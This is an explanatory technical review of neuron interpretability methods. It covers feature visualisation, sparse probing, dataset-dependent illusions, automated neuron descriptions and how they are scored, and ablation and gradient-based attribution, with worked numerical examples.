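For images, most of the difficulty is in choosing the regulariser, R. Without it, the result is usually an unrecognisable pattern of fine detail. To avoid this, researchers have blurred the image between steps, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and shifted the image slightly at random. Nguyen and colleagues added a method that updates the centre of the image more than the edges, because earlier methods often produced many ostrich heads instead of one ostrich. These methods produce clearer pictures, but a viewer can easily mistake an effect of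 the regulariser for something the neuron responds to. For example, a single object in the middle of the picture may reflect only the bias towards the centre.

### Separate images for separate triggers

A single synthesised image can't properly show all the different kinds of input that make a neuron fire. The output neuron for "bell pepper" in an AlexNet-like network has to fire on red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open. When the search for an image that activates this neuron starts from noise, different parts of the image can come to resemble different kinds of pepper.

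To find the different kinds of image that make a neuron fire, Nguyen and colleagues ran activation maximisation from several starting images. They recorded a late layer's activations for each of the roughly 1,300 training images in a class, compressed these activations to two dimensions and divided the images into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest to its centre and used this blurry average as a starting image. For the "grocery store" neuron, the method generated separate pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park.

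Those are output neurons, which were each assigned to a class in training. For each hidden neuron, Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most and clustered them. In the first two layers, the resulting pictures for a neuron hardly differed. From the third layer on they varied more, first in colour and pose and later in the kind of object. One neuron in the sixth layer seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top 15 images also included whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that it might respond to "something underwater". They couldn't rule out that it mixed separate concepts, and two other visualisation methods didn't settle the question.

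The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many meanings the neuron has. Some starting points also produced unexpected pictures. A cluster of stuffed peppers produced whole peppers, possibly because the neuron gives little weight to the stuffing. For one hidden neuron, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into what looked like a yellow dog.

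### How far to trust synthesised images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020), participants who saw synthesised images predicted activations correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural images that produced high activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that larger models, larger datasets and newer architectures did not make single units easier to interpret.

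In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether a network processes synthesised images the way it processes real ones. They synthesised images for the output neurons of Inception-V1, an image model, because the correct meaning of each output neuron is known. A good synthesised image for "cat" should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity between activations as a correlation, scaled so that 1 is the typical value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

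The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, photographs of cats had about as much in common with the synthesised cat as with photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, so it went beyond the differences in colour and texture that one might expect of a synthesised image. The image may still show what the neuron is sensitive to, but it is poor evidence of how the network recognises a real cat.

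Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can solve one basic problem, which is that the highest and lowest points of a function say very little about the rest of it. Compare the example neuron with a second neuron that has weights (0.5, 3, −1) and the same bias of −1. If every input is between 0 and 1, their weighted sums have the same maximum and minimum, at the same inputs:

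| Input | Example neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the maximum | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 0, 1), the minimum | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |

Activation maximisation gives identical results for both neurons, yet with ReLU, the example neuron fires on (1, 0, 0) and the second neuron doesn't. The proof covers neural networks in general and even functions as simple as a weighted sum of two or more inputs. For these functions, someone who knows only the two extremes can't be sure of doing better than always guessing the midpoint between them.

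This result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't contradict Borowski's finding that people predict activations better than chance. It supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use synthesised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside real examples. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthesised images show almost anything while hardly changing its behaviour on real images.

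### Sparse probes

Sparse probing starts with a concept, such as French text, and looks for neurons that predict it, whereas the methods so far start with a neuron and look for the inputs that make it fire. Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons, so training a 1-sparse probe means finding the single best neuron. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as k grows, since a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 167 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the property and text without it. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best group among those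 neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, retrained it, and repeated until k were left.

They then tested each probe on new text, using two measures:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real cases

Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the concept, or several things at once. For example, one neuron in the largest model responded to every passive verb but also to neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the concept. Another neuron in the same model responded to most verbs but not passive ones.

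The neuron a probe selects depends heavily on the negative examples, the text without the property. Suppose a researcher uses politicians' names to look for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the negative examples are other people's names, the probe may select a neuron that responds to anything political. If they are random words, it may select one that responds to any person's name, because few random words are names.

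Researchers can also miss a trigger that is rare among the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of research papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95 out of 1. But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations over all the text. The rest were section headings, which were so rare among the random negative examples that they barely affected the score.

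Despite these problems, the probes found some very selective neurons, mostly in middle layers. One fired on French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Gurnee and colleagues considered such neurons monosemantic but stressed how hard this is to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in text that wasn't French, and ruling out every rare trigger would mean searching billions of tokens.

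Detecting other concepts took several neurons. In one layer, three neurons each responded to "social security" more than to phrases with only one of the two words, but each also fired on many unrelated phrases. Suppose all three have an activation of 3 on "social security", and each has an activation of 5 on a different unrelated phrase, where the other two are at 0. No threshold on a single neuron can pick out "social security", but the sum of the three is 9 for "social security" and 5 for each unrelated phrase. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

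A probe may need several neurons even if each one has only one meaning. A probe for athletes might need one neuron per sport, while a probe for living female footballers might combine a neuron for being alive, one for gender and one for football. Researchers can recognise the first case by checking whether the neurons fire on different people. The second case is harder to tell from neurons with mixed meanings, because its neurons fire together. Gurnee and colleagues' "athlete" neurons responded to sports in general, except the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

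A 1-sparse probe reads only one neuron, so it avoids the problem that Haufe and colleagues described, in which an input gets a weight only because it cancels noise in another input. But no probe can establish that the model uses the neuron it found.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

A researcher who reads a neuron's top examples from only one dataset may find a clear pattern that disappears in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence, not a neuron in an MLP layer.

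"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examined BERT's neurons using four collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described events. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A careful reader who saw only one of these lists could have concluded that the neuron responds to the pattern in that list.

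To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it held top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

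Across the four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, which agrees with Szegedy and colleagues' result. This is less surprising here because the coordinates of BERT's output vector don't each pass through their own nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect them to carry separate meanings.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, each collection covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could use BERT's vectors alone to tell which collection a sentence came from, so the top sentences from each collection came from different regions of the vector space. Second, sentences about similar things have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Third, people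 see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

The first two causes could also explain why Szegedy and colleagues found coherent lists of images for random directions. If similar images have similar activations, the top images for almost any direction will resemble each other.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked the whole activation range. They divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. In each collection, the count rose or fell steadily across all five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far above the rate expected by chance, which is close to zero. Some of the associations were therefore real, but most of those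 found in one collection didn't appear in all the others.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, the user testingthewaters raised the same question about recent work on neurons, asking which texts Tigges and colleagues had based their results on. An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where a model's behaviour is hardest to predict. The post doesn't show that this happens, but it suggests kinds of text to check.

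### Different concepts in different ranges

Top examples also miss any concept that produces moderate activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found that a neuron's activation often falls within a characteristic range for each concept. They studied BERT, a smaller version of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, and they too used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output vector.

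They took texts that already had labels, such as news articles marked as world, sports, business or technology. For each neuron and label, they calculated the average activation μ and the standard deviation σ, and defined the concept's range as

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 5 on technology articles, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Within 2.5 standard deviations of each average, the activation ranges from 1 to 3 for business and from 3.5 to 6.5 for technology. The articles that activate the neuron most would all be about technology, even though its activation also separates business articles from the rest.

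The formula fits because each label's activations were close to a bell curve in nearly all neurons. The real ranges were less distinct than in this example, and they overlapped heavily in early layers and in neurons that activated weakly for the concept. In GPT-2, clearly separate ranges began to appear around the fifth or sixth layer.

Haider and colleagues read examples from the bottom, middle and top of a range in Llama. Neuron 2587 responded mainly to business news. Articles near the average were about earnings and share prices, while those near the upper edge were about business software and chip design. Articles near the lower edge had an international theme, such as a stock exchange planning an office in Hong Kong. These examples suggest that the subject changes gradually within a label.

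The researchers also tried to make models fail on one category while still recognising the others. They set many neurons to zero, either always or only when a neuron's activation was in the target category's range. In GPT-2, on a dataset with 14 categories, both methods cut accuracy on the target by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points when the neurons were always zero and by 1.5 points with ranges. In Llama, on the news articles, accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the neurons were always zero and by 48 points with ranges, so the ranges there overlapped considerably.

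A range also describes only the labelled texts. Even if most business articles have activations between 1 and 3, a recipe or a line of code could also produce an activation of 2. The bell curves may not fit neurons in MLP layers either. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs exactly zero for every negative weighted sum, which a bell curve can't describe.

### Sampling the whole range

A researcher can avoid most of these errors by changing how the examples are chosen. The following procedure is for one neuron in a language model:

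1. Choose at least four datasets that differ in kind, for example web pages, novels, code and conversations, and keep their results separate. Add some unusual text. The LessWrong post suggests gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt.
2. Record the activation at every token. For a gated neuron, record the gate and up sums too.
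3. Divide the range from the lowest to the highest activation into bands of equal width, with a boundary at zero so that no band mixes the two poles. Bands with equal numbers of tokens would be a poor choice, because nearly all of them would be close to zero.
4. Draw the same number of passages at random from each band in each dataset. If the activations run from −4 to 12, bands of width 2 give eight bands, and ten passages per band from four datasets make 320 passages. Some bands may have fewer than ten passages, which is worth noting in itself.
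5. Look separately at the highest activations in text where the suspected concept should be absent. For a supposed French neuron, this means text with as little French as possible. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this for finding rare triggers that random samples and averages miss.
6. Mix in random passages and top passages for a few random directions, and hide the source of each passage from whoever looks for patterns. If the random directions appear just as meaningful, a pattern in the neuron's passages is weak evidence that the neuron is special.
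7. Weight each band by how many of the neuron's firings it contains. Suppose a concept appears in 90% of passages in the top band and 20% of those in a lower band, and the lower band contains 95% of all firings. The concept then accounts for 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20%, or about 24% of firings, although the top examples would have suggested 90%.
8. Look for patterns in half of the passages and check them on the other half, along with a dataset that played no part in the search.

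## Writing a description of a neuron and scoring it

Once a researcher has collected passages on which a neuron fires, someone has to describe what the passages have in common. In a test reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a human expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that speed, one person would need about nine years of full-time work to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions, and they need an automatic way to check them too.

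### Explain, simulate and score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL and then to test those descriptions.

GPT-4 first acts as the explainer. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the neuron's highest activations. The explainer receives a list of their tokens, each with its activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. After a few solved examples for other neurons, it writes a short description. The scale discards negative activations, which loses little with GPT-2's GELU neurons but would hide the inputs that give a gated neuron strongly negative activations.

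GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It receives only the description and some new excerpts, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. For every token, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If the simulator gives 60% to 0, 30% to 5 and 10% to 10, the simulated activation is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5.

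The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s over all tokens:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Choi and colleagues use the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st" as an example, with the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications". The sentence has eight tokens. With invented activations, the calculation looks like this:

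| Token | Real a | Simulated s | a − 2 | s − 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| missions | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| are | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| due | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| September | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| (space) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| st | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 60, and more than half of that comes from the token "due". The squares of the fourth column add up to 88 and those of the fifth to 64, so the score is 60 / √(88 × 64), or about 0.80. The simulated activations are twice as high as the real ones on average, but this doesn't affect the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

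A rival description, "the word 'due'", might lead the simulator to predict 10 on that token and 0 elsewhere. It would score 0.91 on this sentence, higher than the first description's score. We can't tell from this sentence alone whether it is the better description, because that depends on how the neuron responds to "due to bad weather".

### How GPT-2 XL's neurons scored

The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these well-explained neurons "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. Neurons in larger models also scored much worse than those in smaller ones.

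OpenAI suggested that a neuron may score low because it represents many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. The score may also be low because the explainer missed a simple pattern or the simulator misapplied a good description.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the awkward list format caused the low scores. They instead gave the explainer the plain text, followed by the tokens on which the neuron fired most. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, this raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the score barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. A clearer format therefore helps a weak explainer, but the list format doesn't account for most of the low scores.

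Five members of Lee's team also rated descriptions without knowing which format had produced them. For neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original work, they gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of about 4.3 out of 5. Yet simulations for neurons chosen in the same way reached a correlation of only about 0.22. Part of this gap may come from the simulator, a version of GPT-3.5. But raters also usually compare a description only with the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out the same weakness in *Beyond Top Activations*.

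Bills and colleagues had a second score that takes the model's output into account. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give it as

ablation score = 1 − (change in predictions with simulated activations) / (change in predictions with the average activation)

The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities change. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation. If the first replacement changes the predictions by 0.02 and the second by 0.08, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. This method penalises errors in the simulation only when they affect GPT-2's predictions. It takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

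They also looked for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. Starting from a random direction in layer 10, they had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated both steps. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the researchers had optimised them, but not the neurons, for this score.

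### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each one fired on everything its description covered and nothing else.

For each neuron, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. If the neuron didn't fire, they counted a false positive. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. Those that didn't were false negatives. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

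The descriptions had a precision of 0.64, meaning the neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and a recall of 0.50, meaning the description covered half of the examples on which the neuron fired. The average F1 score was 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the descriptions contained information about their own neurons.

The test counted any activation above zero as firing. This made it strict in one respect, because a description of what makes a neuron fire strongly could lose recall by missing activations too small to matter.

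Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. Their GPT-4 scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a range narrow enough to weaken any correlation, but Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in how those scores were calculated. Each score used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it. The description will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

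EleutherAI, a research group that develops tools for describing neurons automatically, calls this a bias towards recall. Its example is a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the unit fires, but it also covers "bus stop", where the unit doesn't fire. Random excerpts seldom contain "stop", so the test rarely exposes the error.

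Some of the mistakes that Huang and colleagues found suggest better descriptions. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but the neuron fired about as strongly on "major", "significant" and "enormous". Of 100 descriptions with false negatives, at least six left out opposites in this way. Another neuron, described as responding to days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days without "on" before them. In most cases, however, the extra triggers were coherent concepts unrelated to the description.

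Vague wording makes such errors harder to catch. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Two people could reasonably disagree about whether this covers mozzarella, and so give the same description different scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language.

They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers in the way their descriptions suggested. In their hypothetical example, a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher runs the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, records the activations of the supposed "year" neurons, and inserts them into the original run. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The tasks they gave GPT-2 XL included converting miles to kilometres,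 choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

On most tasks of this kind, replacing the neurons whose descriptions scored best had about as much effect as replacing random neurons. Replacing neurons described as responding to numbers had somewhat more effect. Replacing neurons picked because their activations followed the relevant tokens had much more, but it took hundreds of them to produce a large effect, and the researchers found no task in which a single neuron was enough.

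This is a serious problem for anyone using the descriptions to edit a model. It is weaker evidence against them as descriptions of what triggers a neuron, because they don't cover its effects. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that fires on full stops might be making a capital letter more likely to come next or counting sentences, and that its method couldn't distinguish the two.

### More drafts and a better simulator

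Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so they described each one's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron activated most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

The explainer received 10 to 20 excerpts with the strongly activating tokens marked, and wrote 25 descriptions for each pole. The simulator scored all of them, and the researchers kept the best. They show five drafts for one neuron. Three vague ones about technical terms or reliability scored 0.08 or less, and one about capital letters scored 0.28. The best draft, which scored 0.86, listed word fragments containing "ab", including "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ". The researchers also trained the explainer further on winning descriptions and trained a small model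 to act as the simulator. The work cost about $21,000 in total, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert could also check scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so the automatic method's advantage may come partly from having more attempts. When an ordinary Llama model replaced the specially trained simulator, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34, respectively.

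The descriptions hadn't changed, so the 0.23 drop shows how much a score depends on the simulator. For that reason, the rise from 0.151 in GPT-2 XL to 0.61 here doesn't show that descriptions became four times better. The model, the text and the mix of excerpts also differed, with 20 top excerpts to every 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise.

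Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that short descriptions from more recent work by Tigges and colleagues can also predict strong activations.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has several meanings, a single description is either incomplete or vague. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to give each meaning its own description. They have GPT-4o write broad drafts from a neuron's top excerpts and split the drafts into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol # in code comments". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and one condition from each group becomes a separate description. GPT-4o then uses the simulator's scores to revise each description for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round.

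The revisions raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model and layer. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The baseline was the same clustered descriptions before revision, so the gain doesn't show that splitting a neuron's behaviour into clusters helps. Some of the gain may come from picking the best of up to 40 candidates, if the researchers selected and scored them on the same texts. When Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on new texts instead of the ones used for selection, the scores differed by an average of 0.04 and were often slightly lower.

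NeuronScope found about five clusters per neuron in Llama and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The algorithm groups pieces of GPT-4o's drafts rather than the neuron's activations, so the number of clusters isn't a count of the neuron's meanings. For example, one neuron's top excerpts contained strings such as "homedepot" and "americanstandard", and NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: distinctive parts of domain names, brand names made by joining words, and names written in a programmer's style without spaces. All three could describe the same thing, words run together. The sample also wasn't typical, because Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

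### Why rare firing makes descriptions look better than they are

Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000. A judge, human or machine, reads its description and flags the passages on which the neuron should fire. The judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The share of flagged passages on which the neuron really fires is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

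so only about 2% of the flags are correct. Almost all passages are ones on which the neuron doesn't fire, and 5% of a very large number swamps 95% of a small one. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of passage hides this completely:

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on which the neuron fires | 100 | 100 |
| Passages on which it doesn't | 100 | 99,900 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 95 |
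| False alarms | 5 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 1.9% |
| Correlation between flags and firing | 0.90 | 0.13 |

For half of its flags to be correct, the judge could raise a false alarm on only about one in 1,000 passages where the neuron is silent. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about 3,000 such passages, even if the judge raised no false alarms on them.

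The choice of measure also matters. In the same 100,000 passages, a judge who never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether a measure's score changes after many correct labels are removed or many wrong ones are added. These labels record which inputs fit a description. If a description fits exactly the 100 passages on which the neuron fires, deleting half of those labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

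Five of the 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Bills and colleagues were therefore right to use correlation, but they weakened their method by applying it to a sample in which half of the excerpts were top examples.

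### Checking a published label

Anyone can now look up a neuron's description online, usually with a score beside it. Before relying on one, a reader can go through these checks:

1. Find out which pole the label describes, and whether it covers triggers or effects.
2. Look at where the example texts came from and whether they include more than the neuron's top activations.
3. Check how the neuron was chosen. A few impressive labels from 300,000 neurons are compatible with an average score of 0.15.
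4. Find out what the score measures. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such labels, has a "fuzz" score that asks a model whether highlighted tokens fit the label. The positive examples come from the whole range of activations, which is good, but the negative ones have random tokens highlighted, and those are easy to reject.
5. Compare scores only if they come from the same simulator and the same mix of texts. Prefer scores on texts that played no part in choosing the label.
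6. Look for a control, such as the score of the same label on a random neuron.
7. Reword the label until it could be wrong. "Related to food" is hard to refute, whereas "names of Italian dishes" is easy to test.
8. Write twenty sentences that fit the label and twenty near misses, including opposites and the same words in other contexts, and run them through the model. For "days of the week", the near misses should include "on Google", and the sentences that fit should include some where no "on" comes before the day.
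9. Estimate how often the neuron fires in ordinary text, and use that rate to work out how many of the label's predictions would be correct.

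## Removing neurons to test what they do

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model hardly uses the neuron. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers change its activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset, so the neuron adds the same vector on every input. If a neuron's activation is 3 on every token, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation removes a constant that later layers adapted to in training. This may do a lot of damage even though the neuron carried no information about the input.

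Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that ranked among the most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They call these neurons "always on" and leave them running when removing others. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from their analysis of the chat version of the same model because these turned up for every task. Three of the four "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues name are among those 12.

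Zero ablation can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, which is one reason to prefer mean ablation. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in image networks. One possible reason is that those networks used ReLU. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest averages 1, so mean ablation sets it to a value it never normally outputs.

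Researchers can also replace a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input, a method called activation patching. For example, replacing the activation on "The parents" with the one on "The parent" tests whether the neuron carries the difference between plural and singular, without removing the information the two inputs share.

### Necessary and sufficient groups

A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if removing the group changes the prediction, and sufficient if removing the other neurons leaves the prediction unchanged. Researchers may remove the other neurons in one layer or in the whole model, so a claim of sufficiency means little unless the reader knows which neurons they removed.

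Shilov and colleagues measure changes in a prediction with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i before the ablation and qᵢ is its probability afterwards. If the probabilities don't change, the KL divergence is 0. If the model gave one token a probability of 100% before the ablation, a KL divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, 0.7 means that it fell to 50%, and 5 means that it fell below 1%.

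Arora and colleagues use a score for the task instead, such as the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", and define

faithfulness = (score with only the group − score with no neurons) / (full score − score with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average value. If the full model scores 5, the model with no neurons scores 1, and the group alone scores 4.8, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The same formula with only the group removed gives completeness, which should be close to 0. If the model still scored 3 without the group, completeness would be 0.5, meaning the other neurons could produce half of the full model's gain over the no-neuron score.

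Removing neurons one at a time can miss neurons that back each other up. Suppose two neurons each add 5 to the weighted sum of a sigmoid neuron that has no other inputs. With both in place, its output is σ(10) = 0.99995. Removing either neuron lowers the output to σ(5) = 0.993, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. Someone who tested each neuron separately would report that neither matters. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since even 20 neurons have about a million combinations.

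Some training methods encourage networks to develop backups for their neurons. Dropout does this by switching off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same share of neurons as dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels got worse much faster than networks trained on correct labels.

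### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

Each ablation requires a run of the model, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. Attribution is a cheaper estimate that covers all of them at once:

estimated change = (new activation − old activation) × ∂m/∂a

Here m is the output score and a is the neuron's activation. One backward pass gives the gradient ∂m/∂a for every neuron. Zero ablation changes the activation from a to 0, so the size of the estimate is a times the gradient.

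The estimate assumes the slope stays constant up to the new value, which is badly wrong when the unit is saturated. Take a sigmoid unit with a single input of weight 1 and no bias, so that z equals the input. At z = 5, removing the input changes the output by σ(5) − σ(0) = 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493. The slope at 5 is 0.00665, so the estimate, which is the gradient times the input, is only 0.033.

| z | Change when the input is removed | Gradient times input |
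|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.0005 |

The estimate is fairly good at z = 1, but it is 15 times too small at z = 5 and about 1,000 times too small at z = 10. Ranking neurons by gradient can therefore miss some of the most important ones.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. They choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and average the gradient along the way:

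IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

In integrated gradients, the attributions of all inputs add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′), the network's output at x minus its output at the baseline x′. This is because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change.

For the sigmoid at z = 5 with a baseline of 0, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 0.235, 0.149, 0.070, 0.028 and 0.011. Their average times 5 is 0.494, very close to the true change in output of 0.493. Most of it comes from the start of the path, where the sigmoid is steep.

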